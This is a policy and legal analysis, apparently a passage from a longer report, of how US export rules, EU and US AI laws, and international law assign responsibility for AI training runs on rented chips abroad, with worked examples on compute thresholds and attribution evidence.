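The checks continue after delivery, because BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a new transfer, even if the chips never move. An operator that bought 10,000 H100s for Malaysian customers would need authorisation before renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The requirement applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, even if they had no part in importing it. According to National Law Review's summary of the rule, a seller that ships chips without a licence must tell the recipient about this requirement and about BIS's KYC guidance.

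American export controls can still apply to a chip abroad because they attach to the item. Some other export rules exempt a foreign product if its American content is small enough. The new rule removes that exemption for covered chips of American origin when the reexporter or transferor knows of a prohibited use.

The table sets out the duties as they would fall on the different firms in a rental chain.

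| Party | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Seller of chips or servers | Obtain information about the data centre's customer checks and keep it; get a licence if it knows, or must presume, that covered companies have access above the threshold; warn the recipient about changes of use |
| Operator of a foreign data centre | Establish who owns and controls its customers; get authorisation before giving covered companies access above the threshold |
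| Reseller that holds no chips | No clear duty of its own, although the data centre needs its answers |
| Operator of a data centre in the United States | Nothing under this rule |

The rule targets firms that send or hold hardware, which makes resellers a weak point. A data centre can compensate by requiring disclosure in its contract with a reseller and cutting the reseller off if it does not comply.

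### Rentals that began before the rule

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster quotes the rule.

WilmerHale points out two gaps in this provision. The rule does not define "significant", although BIS seems to have the 12,000,000 TPP threshold in mind. The rule also does not specify which prohibition the licence would lift. If an operator already has its chips and is not changing how it uses them, there may be no export or transfer to license.

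Applications could still give BIS valuable evidence, because an operator that wants to continue serving a Chinese customer would presumably have to tell BIS who the customer is and how much computing power it uses. Until now, outsiders have had to infer such facts from prices, revenue figures and unnamed sources.

Some of these operators may already have broken the earlier rule, because BIS now maintains that its 2023 wording covered certain rentals. In the preamble to the new rule, it interprets "for an entity" as including exports on behalf of a covered company that is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than 50 per cent of the centre's total compute. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

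The older and new controls can produce different results for the same site. The examples below are invented, and all the named customers are Chinese.

| Data centre and customers | New threshold of 12,000,000 TPP | Older control, as BIS reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s; one company rents 600 | Not exceeded (9.5 million) | Covered, because one company uses 60 per cent |
| 100,000 H100s; one company rents 1,000 | Exceeded (15.8 million) | Probably not covered, because it uses 1 per cent |
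| 100,000 H100s; three companies rent 20,000 each | Exceeded (950 million) | Unclear, because no company alone uses more than half |

The 50 per cent test requires a reliable total for the whole site as well as the customer's share. Published figures rarely provide both. DayOne's figure for its largest customer, for instance, is a share of revenue, not of computing power.

### Five countries and the exceptions

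The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them or why. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries and can add others. Holland & Knight lists a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, which the other law firms do not mention in their summaries of the new requirements.

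In the five countries, the destination requirement does not apply to recipients that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. The supplier must instead send BIS a monthly report listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP and the quantity. With these reports, BIS could link a batch of chips in Johor to an American cloud company within weeks, but it could not necessarily identify that company's tenants, especially any who signed up later.

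American companies get no such exemption from the data centre rule. If the rule had been in force when Tencent reportedly signed its lease with Oracle, the shipments could have been exempt from the five-country requirement because Oracle has its headquarters in the United States, but the restriction on serving Tencent would still have applied.

The data centre rule does not apply if a centre gives covered companies computing power only for a "commercial recommender system" and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Online shops and social media companies use such systems to rank or suggest products or content for each visitor. This exception does not cover any system that generates new content.

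Here a supplier does need to know what the chips are used for. A recommender system also has to be trained, so a test that only distinguishes training from inference could not show whether a customer was staying within the exception. A tenant could run a real recommender system by day and train a language model on the same chips at night, and a bare-metal provider might have to rely on the tenant's word about what it ran.

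The Commerce Department also wants host states to help with enforcement. According to The Vanguard USA, the department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that China's Foreign Ministry has accused Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries and of "overstretching the concept of national security". Governments in South-East Asia may therefore face pressure from both sides over the same customer records.

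### Does BIS have the authority?

The main legal dispute is whether BIS may regulate the use of a chip after a lawful export. BIS gets its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the law firm WilmerHale doubts that the act covers every part of the rule. The firm's best evidence is that BIS used to advise that computing services fell outside its regulations, and later supported a bill to give it authority over remote access.

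The House of Representatives passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. It was still pending in the Senate when the rule took effect. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* noted that only about 31 days remained before the Senate adjourned. Nvidia has told customers that the bill could expose cloud providers and their clients to legal action.

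BIS's support for the bill does not settle whether it already has the power, because an agency can support a bill to remove doubts about a power it has. The answer may also differ from one part of the rule to another. BIS's case is strongest when it requires a licence to ship a new chip, even if its decision depends on who will use the chip remotely. Its case is weaker where an operator already has the chips and only the customer changes, because BIS has to call that change a transfer. It is weakest for existing services, where nothing may have moved or changed.

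Congress may instead resolve the matter through the AI Overwatch Act, which would mainly ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but also contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI firms. Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act. The AI Overwatch Act was not yet law, and the courts could interpret its final wording differently from BIS.

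### Were some past rentals already illegal?

If BIS is right about the 2023 wording, some suppliers in the real South-East Asian cases broke the rules years ago, though newspapers and think tanks generally described those cases as lawful. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions "contestable", and a National Law Review blog post mocks the agency for finding a prohibition that companies were apparently supposed to have known about since 2023.

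BIS can reconcile its claim with its earlier advice, at least in theory, because the advice concerned renting out computing power and the 2023 control concerned exporting chips. A supplier that shipped servers to Malaysia specifically so that ByteDance could use most of them might have exported them "for" ByteDance, even though the later rental was only a service.

That argument is less convincing if the Chinese customer came along only after the chips had arrived, since the seller could not have exported them for that customer. BIS would need evidence of what the parties planned when the chips were shipped. A prepayment such as Apex's could be important, because it is easier to connect the export's purpose to a customer who financed the hardware before delivery. Even then, companies could argue that BIS had not given them fair warning.

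Following the advice to self-report may reduce an operator's penalty, but it also gives investigators a signed account of who used the chips. A company that believes BIS has misread its own rule has little reason to self-report.

### What the threshold and the border leave out

The rule does not cover chips in American data centres, because nobody has exported them. A National Law Review blog post draws this conclusion from the rule's wording, which refers throughout to exports, transfers within foreign countries and "foreign" data centres. A Chinese company could rent 32,000 H100s in Texas without triggering the rule, although renting 758 in Johor might require a licence. The 2024 proposal on foreign customers would have covered the Texan rental. American investigators could at least demand the Texan provider's records under American law, which is much harder to do abroad.

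Companies and critics of China can both object to the threshold. WilmerHale considers it "notably low" because it is less than half of what a single buyer could have received each year under the AI Diffusion Rule. At the market price used earlier, 758 H100s cost about $19 million a year, so the checks will affect many ordinary commercial contracts. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to pay particular attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. A cluster of 758 H100s uses roughly a tenth of that power and would be very hard to spot in satellite images.

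A higher threshold would spare many small operators, but it would let a developer do more at each unlinked site. The 153-day estimate for a model like DeepSeek-V3 suggests that a large increase would leave serious training unregulated. A lower threshold would cover more training, but it would require sellers to investigate many customers who could never train a leading model. BIS has fixed the threshold in TPP, so operators will need fewer chips to reach it as each generation gets faster.

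### Early effects

In early November, before the rule appeared, three people told Reuters that Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared new restrictions, as The Business Times reported. A large Chinese cloud provider had discussed this internally, and smaller AI laboratories were considering similar steps.

Nvidia's reported 51 per cent rule for its partners also came before BIS's announcement. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) covered it on 3 November, almost two weeks earlier. According to Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026), it was uncertain whether partners had to comply. A partner that kept Chinese firms below 50 per cent of the compute at every site would have passed the 50 per cent test that BIS later described, but could still have been far above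 the new licence threshold. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's limit would allow Chinese customers to rent 49,000, about 65 times the number at which BIS requires a licence.

Soon after the rule appeared, chip sellers became stricter than either limit. They told neoclouds that to keep buying Nvidia's chips, they must accept no Chinese customers at all, according to a CNBC report that Singh summarises in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. The sellers have an obvious reason to be cautious, since it is easier to turn away a small Chinese customer than to work out whether it would take the whole site over 12,000,000 TPP.

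A total ban may make attribution harder in one respect, because a Chinese company that could once rent under its own name now has a reason to use a local intermediary, whose name would then appear in the provider's records instead. Whether this happens depends on how carefully sellers and data centres question the firms that replace their Chinese customers.

Nvidia has also stopped shipments. Three people told the Financial Times that server makers such as Dell and Supermicro had told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. According to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, which republished the story, it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. An executive at a cloud provider complained that there was "no guidance on execution" and that nobody knew how to apply for the 90-day licence.

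Aolani, a Singapore-based cloud company, planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, but the project already seems to be in trouble. Two people said some bankers had stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for it, and that ByteDance might withdraw. Neither company responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

Moonshot has reportedly cancelled a $150 million contract to lease a cluster of Nvidia B300 chips from a South-East Asian neocloud in an Indonesian data centre, which was due to start operating as early as 2027. The Jakarta Post took this from The Information, an American technology publication that cited two people with direct knowledge of the deal. Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the price upfront, compared with around 15 per cent in a typical contract.

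The reported price shows that the cluster was almost certainly above the threshold. If it had contained only 222 B300s, the largest number that stays below 12,000,000 TPP, Moonshot would have been paying about $676,000 per chip:

$150 million ÷ 222 ≈ $676,000

A system of eight such chips sold for about $600,000 on the international market. The neocloud would therefore have needed a licence to serve Moonshot and, unless it had an American parent, another to bring the chips into Indonesia.

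## Which firm and which state answer for a training run?

American export controls place most of their duties on firms that sell or hold chips, while AI model laws in the European Union, California and New York apply to whoever trains a model or supplies it to others. Owning the chips does not by itself make a firm responsible under these laws. International law holds states responsible for much less. A government does not answer for a company's training run merely because the company is headquartered in its country or the chips are on its territory.

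### Providers and frontier developers

The EU's AI Act regulates the "provider" of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider is any person, company or public authority that "develops" such a model, or has someone else develop it, and "places it on the market" under its own name or trademark. A model counts as placed on the market if it is offered as a download or through a chatbot, or if it is used internally in a way that is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union. Providers outside the Union have the same duties as those inside it. But a group that trains a model only for use in State C, however large the run, has not placed it on the Union market.

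The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces these duties, and it intends to follow the interpretation in its guidelines.

California's SB 53 regulates "frontier developers". AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines one as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words. The governor signed the amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

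| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Provider | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| What it does | Develops a model, or has it developed, and "places it on the market" | "Trained, or initiated the training of" a model | The same as in California |
| Training compute | Above 10²³ FLOP, with more duties above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Size of the firm | Does not affect the definition | More duties if the firm and its affiliates earn over $500 million a year | The same as in California |
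| Public authorities | Can be providers | Not mentioned in the definition | Outside the definition of a "person" |

None of these definitions mentions the owner of the chips, the operator of the data centre or the holder of the cloud contract. That suits the duties involved, because a frontier developer has to assess what its model could do and report serious incidents, and a neocloud that never sees the model could do neither. But it also means that a regulator has to identify the party farthest from the hardware.

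In the invented chain, that party is the group in State C, which directed the run and kept the model. It is the developer under all three laws if it supplies the model in Europe and has the necessary link to New York. The financing company, the building operator, the neocloud and the reseller have no duties under these definitions. The subsidiary in State B, which only signed the contract, might become the provider in Europe if the group let it release the model under its own name, because a company that has a model developed for it and then supplies that model also counts as a provider.

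Before rounding, the run comes to about 9.95 × 10²⁵ operations, just short of the 10²⁶ threshold in both American laws. Both laws also count later fine-tuning by the developer, so about ten more hours of it on the same chips would take the total past the threshold.

New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". If the group's research office were in Manhattan instead of State D, the engineers' work there would probably bring the model under the law, even if every chip were in State A. A regulator who looked only for data centres in New York would therefore miss this run.

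### Joint runs, contractors and subsidiaries

When several organisations train a model together, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, though it may decide that the consortium itself is. Covenant-72B, trained by volunteers who joined over the internet, was large enough to pass the EU's lower threshold. Under the Commission's approach, its coordinator, Covenant AI, would probably be the provider in Europe, rather than the people who contributed chips. This approach works as long as somebody coordinates the run.

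A client may also pay a contractor to train a model and receive the finished file. The Commission's guidelines make the client the provider if it puts the model on the market. The American wording could cover both firms, since the contractor trained the model and the client initiated the training. That would help an investigator, who could ask a contractor within reach for its records even if the client was abroad or unknown. In New York, each firm could still argue that the other was responsible for any harm, which the act expressly allows a large developer to do.

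A group cannot avoid the rules for large developers by using a small subsidiary, because California and New York both count the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control). Neither state expressly adds up affiliates' computing, however. If four subsidiaries each carried out a quarter of a run slightly above 10²⁶ operations, none would reach the threshold by itself. New York's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which fits the four subsidiaries well. California's list of definitions does not include "person", so its attorney general might have to show that the parent initiated the whole run.

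New York will also require large frontier developers to disclose their owners. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, they must file a disclosure statement before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 per cent of the developer, a much stricter threshold than the 25 per cent in Egan and Heim's proposal for cloud customers. For a company that is publicly traded or has a publicly traded parent, the threshold is 50 per cent. A listed group with scattered shareholders may have no owner to report, but its wholly owned subsidiary would have to name the group, which gives an investigator the needed link between the developer and its parent.

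The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed. The penalty for failing to file, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. A firm that spent $190 million on chips could afford that for years. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation of the act's main duties and up to $3 million for each later one, but these amounts are also small compared with the cost of the run. The rules will work best on companies that want to do business openly in New York.

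### Modified and anonymous models

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so regulators need a rule for when whoever modifies a model becomes responsible for the result. Under the Commission's test, the modifier becomes the new provider if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 30 days on the 32,000 chips in the invented chain. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, unless the original model carried systemic risk. In that case, the new provider also takes on the duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

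If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, and that model carried systemic risk, the Commission replaces the limit with a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, which the same cluster would reach in three days. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make it easier for others to become providers of modified versions. The Commission expected few modifications to be large enough to make the modifier a provider in 2025.

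California and New York have no such fraction. When a company fine-tunes another company's frontier model, the resulting model has taken more than 10²⁶ operations in total. But the definition of a frontier developer covers computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so a company that added only a little can argue that it is not one.

A developer might also publish a model's parameters anonymously. If it uploads the model to a website that someone else runs, the Commission considers the developer, not the website, to be the provider. The developer might object that it placed nothing on the market "under its own name or trademark". A court would probably resist this reading because it would reward concealment, and the Commission's examples do not require a name. The problem does not arise under the American definitions, which depend only on who trained the model.

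When a model's developer is anonymous, some responsibility can shift to another company in Europe. Suppose the developer releases the model outside the Union and clearly forbids its use in the Union. If a company then builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The regulator could then hold the company responsible, even if it knew nothing about the training run.

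These definitions determine who is responsible once the facts are known, but are less helpful for finding out the facts. California has recognised this. By 1 January 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions and must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered. The European study *Training compute thresholds* suggests that developers should notify the regulator when they commit resources to a run, before training begins. If that notice also named the compute provider, the regulator could compare the developer's account with the provider's while the chips were still in use.

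### When a company's act counts as a state's own

The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts within the United Nations, completed the standard rules on state responsibility in 2001. The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) contains their text. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts regularly rely on them. They provide four main ways to attribute conduct to a state:

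- **State organs.** Ministries, armies and intelligence agencies act for the state, even when they exceed their orders. If State C's army directed the run, it would not matter that a small company in State B had signed the contract.
- **Delegated authority.** A company acts for the state if the law gives it governmental powers and it is using them. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it arrests a passenger, but not when it sells a ticket.
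- **Instructions, direction or control.** A private group's conduct counts if the group was in fact following a state's orders or acting under its control at the time.
- **Later adoption.** A state can become responsible for a private act that it "acknowledges and adopts" as its own.

State ownership alone is not enough for any of these. A state-owned company that trains a chatbot for its customers is doing ordinary business, even if the government appoints its directors. The Carnegie Endowment's count of eleven state-linked Chinese entities seeking restricted technology is useful for finding leads, but a link to the state does not make everything an entity does an act of China. A law that lets a government demand help from any company does not show that the government ordered a particular run.

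Adoption also requires more than approval. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not treat the initial attack as Iran's act, but it held Iran responsible for the continued occupation because the country's leaders had endorsed it and decided to keep the hostages. A government does not adopt a training run when a minister congratulates the company on its new model. If the government declared that the run had been carried out on its behalf and took over the model, its position would be much closer to Iran's.

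A state is responsible for conduct only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations, and no treaty in force limits the size of a training run. Proof that State C's army trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP might therefore be very valuable to an intelligence agency without showing that State C had done anything unlawful. The result would be different under a treaty like the one MIRI proposes, or if the army had obtained the model's parameters by breaking into another government's computers.

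### How much control is enough?

A government that supports an AI company may pay for its chips, set national targets and buy its models. Whether this amounts to "control" depends on how the term is defined, which was first disputed in relation to armed groups.

In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for violations of the laws of war by the contras, rebels whom it had financed, trained and equipped to fight the government of Nicaragua. The court held that this support was not enough to make the violations American acts. Nicaragua would also have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred.

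The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. For an organised armed group, the test required only "overall control". A state had overall control if it financed or equipped the group and also helped to plan its military activity in general, even if it did not order a particular attack.

The two tests conflicted directly over the massacre at Srebrenica. The International Court of Justice applied effective control and concluded that the Bosnian Serb forces' acts of genocide were not attributable to Serbia's predecessor state. The court thought the tribunal had designed overall control to classify an armed conflict, and that using it for state responsibility would make states liable for too much. Cassese (2007), who had been one of the judges in the Tadić case, disagreed in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests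 Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*. The tribunal had drawn on the law of state responsibility to reach its test, which weakens the court's first reason. But the second reason is a choice about how far responsibility should extend, and the court's approach remains the safer guide for a government preparing a claim.

Suppose that State C gives the group in the invented chain $190 million for chips and agrees a five-year research plan with it. Under the effective control test, the subsidy and the plan would not be enough. An accuser would need evidence that officials directed this run, for example by ordering the group to train the model and deciding what it should be able to do. The overall control test would be easier to meet, because the subsidy and the plan are evidence of support and general planning. But the tribunal wrote that test for military organisations, and a court might not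 extend it to a software company.

Chip logs and rental contracts can help identify the group, but they would rarely show who gave it orders. Ministry instructions, meeting minutes or testimony from officials could show this.

### What a host state has to prevent

A state can be responsible for its own failure to act over a training run on its territory, even though hosting the data centre does not by itself make the run attributable to that state. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice found Albania responsible without establishing who had laid the mines, because it concluded that Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

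That case may help a victim state when attribution is incomplete. If State A knew that a run on its territory was being used to prepare a serious cyberattack on another country, that country might have a claim against State A before anyone had identified the developer. The claim would concern State A's failure to take reasonable steps, and would not attribute the training itself to State A.

A state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights, but the court stressed that control of a territory does not by itself prove knowledge of everything that happens there. Almost all training is lawful, so a government that sees only how much power a large data hall uses would have little reason to expect harm. Its inaction would be harder to defend if another government had sent it a specific warning with the address and the names of the machines.

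If the host, State A, deliberately supplied computing power to State C's army, knowing that the army would use it for an unlawful attack, State A could be responsible for its assistance, while State C would remain responsible for the attack. The 2001 articles allow a claim against each state that is responsible for the same wrongful act, but give little guidance on how to divide responsibility among them. *State Responsibility*, a textbook chapter, refers readers to separate principles by Nollkaemper and colleagues on sharing responsibility for an injury to a third state.

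### What would change under the rules for space?

Space law makes it much harder for states to avoid responsibility for what private companies do. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state is responsible for its national activities in space whether a government agency or a company carries them out. The state must authorise and continually supervise the companies' activities. A claimant does not have to prove that the government directed the company.

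The Liability Convention of 1972 makes "launching states" pay for damage. A state is a launching state if it launches a space object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Several states can qualify for one launch, and the victim may claim the full amount from any of them. States that launched the object jointly can settle their shares among themselves afterwards. The victim does not have to prove fault for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight.

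Baker borrowed from nuclear arms control, and Egan and Heim borrowed from banking. Neither addresses this kind of shared liability. A "launching state" rule might apply to the invented chain as follows.

| State | Its part in the run | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| State A | Hosts the chips | Responsible, because it provides the territory |
| State B | Has registered the reseller and the subsidiary | Unclear, because a private company ordered the computing power |
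| State C | Has the group's headquarters | Responsible for supervising the group; also a "launching state" if the government itself ordered the run |
| State D | Hosts the engineers | Unclear, unless the treaty defines directing a run from abroad as a national activity |

The main advantage would be that a victim could start with State A, which is easy to identify from the location of the data centre. State A would then have a strong reason to find out who the tenant was, because it would want State C to pay its share. It could refuse to license data centres that did not disclose their customers. The duty to supervise would also give State C a reason to keep records of its own developers, including those that train abroad.

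Private participation would still cause disputes. Space lawyers disagree about whether a state "procures" a launch when one of its companies buys it. A treaty on compute would have to settle the same question for a subsidiary registered in one country and controlled from another. It could use the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters, as the American export rule does, but State B might object if this test let State C decide how to regulate companies registered in State B.

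The model also depends on knowing which object caused the damage. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. The Soviet Union acknowledged the satellite as its own, and in 1981 it agreed to pay Canada 3 million Canadian dollars. Someone harmed by an AI model might first have to show which model had caused the harm and then find the training run that produced it, because without identifying the run nobody would know which state was State A.

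Unlike a satellite, a model can also exist in thousands of copies, and the copy that did the harm may have been modified years after the original run. Space law keeps the original launching states liable even after a satellite changes owners in orbit. Applying that rule to models would make State A answer for changes it could not have foreseen, so a treaty on compute would need something like the Commission's one-third test to decide when responsibility passes to the modifier.

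Host countries would have good reasons to refuse, since they might earn only electricity fees, taxes and some jobs from a run while accepting unlimited liability for a foreign developer's model. A treaty could cap the liability or require the developer to buy insurance, but states that wanted to attract data centres could still gain business by staying outside it. The Outer Space Treaty had the advantage that governments did nearly all the launching in 1967, whereas private companies already do most of the largest training runs.

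### What Malaysia and Singapore do

Malaysia and Singapore have concentrated on the movement of chips and on offences under their own laws. Neither has accepted liability like that of a launching state under space law.

In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through the country, would need a permit. It also required 30 days' notice for shipments of unlisted goods if the sender knew or had reason to suspect that someone would misuse them. The permits create a record of a server shipped from Malaysia to China, if the exporter tells the truth, but they do not cover a developer in China that rents the same server over a network.

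The Vanguard USA (2026) reported in November on a later plan to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. The plan covers the equipment that stays in place. Officials could compare the imports with the export permits to look for missing chips, and could ask why a site had imported 32,000 chips but used hardly any power.

More disclosure could also affect Malaysia's legal position. A government that receives regular reports on a site will find it harder to claim ignorance of the site's size. It could still truthfully say that it did not know what the tenants were training. A cautious government therefore has a reason not to collect customers' names unless it is confident it can act on what it learns.

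Singapore does not enforce "unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to The Standard, but it acts against companies and people who break its own laws or commit fraud. In October 2025 its police confirmed that they were investigating Megaspeed for "suspected breaches of our domestic laws", although the case had come to public attention after an American senator called for an inquiry in Washington. A year later the home affairs ministry denied that it had investigated Alice Huang's alleged links to Chinese intelligence, but confirmed that the Megaspeed investigation was continuing.

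Singapore's position is reasonable for a country that trades with both the United States and China and has attracted Chinese firms hoping to reduce the risks of the dispute between them, a practice critics call "Singapore-washing". But it leaves American investigators dependent on an overlap between American and Singaporean law. In a separate case, Singapore has charged four people with fraud involving chips. A buyer who lies to a server maker about the final customer may be committing an offence in Singapore, which may give police there a reason to identify that customer. But if a Singaporean company openly rents chips in Malaysia to a Chinese developer, it may have deceived nobody, and the police may have no grounds to demand its usage logs even if the rental breaks an American rule.

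## How certain must an attribution be before a government acts on it?

Police who ask a company for its usage logs need much less evidence than a government that wants to blacklist the company or accuse the state behind it. An unnecessary inquiry wastes officials' time and annoys an innocent firm, but the firm can clear itself. A wrongly blacklisted firm may lose its suppliers within days, and nobody can undo a military strike on the wrong building.

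Decision theory offers a rough rule. Acting makes sense if the probability that the suspect broke the rule is higher than:

*cost of a wrongful action ÷ (cost of a wrongful action + cost of letting a violator go)*

If a needless inquiry does a tenth as much damage as a missed violation, a government should open one when the probability that the attribution is correct exceeds 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9 per cent. If blacklisting an innocent firm does nine times as much damage as letting a violator go, the threshold for blacklisting is 90 per cent. These ratios are invented, and officials who weigh the harms differently will disagree about what to do even if they agree on the evidence.

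The law expresses such thresholds in words.

| Action | Usual standard | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry | A credible lead | A site or customer worth examining |
| Refusing an export licence | An unresolved doubt about the end user | A risk of future misuse |
| Blacklisting a firm | In the United States, reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts | The firm's involvement, or a significant risk of it |
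| Fining or convicting a firm | More likely than not for most civil penalties; beyond reasonable doubt for a crime | What the firm itself did, and often what it knew |
| Accusing a treaty party | Evidence that other parties can examine; "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges before the International Court of Justice | A breach, and the state's responsibility for it |
| Retaliating | No agreed standard, but a court may later ask for proof | The breach, the responsible state and the right target |

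Under the American standard for blacklisting, the Commerce Department was able to list Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, for a "significant risk" of involvement in smuggling without proving that it had smuggled any chips. Refusing a licence requires even less evidence, because the applicant has the missing information and can supply it. The November 2026 export rule relies on this by presuming the worst about a data centre that will not provide enough information about its customers, a presumption that would be unfair in a criminal trial.

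A state that retaliates for an attack may have to prove years later who was responsible. In 1987 a missile hit a tanker under the American flag in Kuwaiti waters, and in 1988 a mine damaged an American warship in the Gulf. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms both times. In 2003 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had not proved Iran's responsibility for either incident. Other mines in the same area had serial numbers that matched Iranian ones, which the judges considered highly suggestive but not conclusive. Serial numbers on AI chips would likewise not prove who had used them.

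### A rare offence and an imperfect check

As with the tests for training workloads, even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms if few customers break the rule. Suppose that 2,000 customers rent large amounts of computing power and 10 of them are violators. A check catches 90 per cent of the violators and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else:

- Violators flagged: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- Others flagged: 0.02 × 1,990 ≈ 40
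- Share of flags that are right: 9 ÷ 49 ≈ 18 per cent

A flag would justify an inquiry under the 9 per cent threshold, but a government that blacklisted every flagged firm would punish 40 innocent firms along with nine guilty ones.

Now suppose the regulator runs a second, independent check with the same error rates on the 49 flagged customers. It flags 8.1 of the nine violators on average, and 0.8 of the 40 others:

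8.1 ÷ (8.1 + 0.8) ≈ 91 per cent

That just passes the 90 per cent threshold for blacklisting, but about two of the ten violators now escape, compared with one under the first check alone.

Good intelligence can make a check's flags as reliable as a second check would. If an informant had narrowed the search to 100 customers, including all ten violators, the first check would have flagged nine violators and about two others, so 83 per cent of its flags would have been right.

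The rise from 18 to 91 per cent holds only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. Suppose the first is a neocloud's review of its customer's contract and the second is a bank's review of the payments. The bank asks for the contract to find out what the payments are for. If the contract falsely names a subsidiary of an innocent group as the end user, both reviews will point to that group, and the second will add no evidence even though it appears to confirm the first.

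If half of the 40 false flags came from false contracts like this one, the second check would wrongly flag all 20 of those customers again, plus about 0.4 more from the other 20. Fewer than 30 per cent of the customers flagged twice would then be violators.

Checks that rely on the same source can also make it easier for a cheat to escape detection. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford, consider a cheat with a 20 per cent chance of evading one check and a 5 per cent chance of evading another. If the checks are independent, the chance of evading both is 1 per cent. But if one false document can defeat both, the chance could be as high as 5 per cent, the same as with the second check alone.

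Investigators should trace each piece of evidence to its source. A bank's record of which account paid the bill and an engineer's testimony are both independent of the contract. A power measurement is also independent, but it cannot make a doubtful name on the contract more reliable.

### What governments learned from cyberattacks

In February 1998, two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them broke into a series of American military computers. The United States was preparing for a possible war with Iraq at the time, and officials at first suspected Iraq of the break-ins.

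Public attribution has become more careful since then, partly because outsiders began to demand evidence. In 2013 the American security firm Mandiant tied a long series of thefts to a unit of the Chinese army in Shanghai and published thousands of technical details that other analysts could check. A year later the Justice Department charged five of the unit's officers.

When a government cannot show its sources, outsiders may doubt its attribution, as they did after the Sony hack. Hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures in November 2014 and leaked its emails and films. Within four weeks the FBI blamed North Korea, citing similarities with earlier attacks but saying that it had to protect some of its sources. Several independent researchers were unconvinced, and one security company suspected a former employee. The United States had already imposed new sanctions when the FBI's director revealed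 that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their real IP addresses, and even this did not satisfy everyone. Outsiders could not follow the evidence from one email account to the next until September 2018, when the Justice Department published a long criminal complaint against a North Korean programmer.

The FBI was probably right, but for nearly four years other governments and the public largely had to trust its word. Unlike the FBI, the White House has not even described the kinds of evidence behind its claim that Moonshot used restricted chips in Thailand.

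A government with a secret source can sometimes use it to find evidence that it can publish. An intercepted message might reveal which reseller signed a contract, and investigators could then look for the reseller's court filings or pledged assets. The government can also show the secret evidence to allies or to a court in confidence. A United Nations group of experts agreed in 2015 that states should substantiate their accusations, but Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that international law does not oblige them to publish their evidence.

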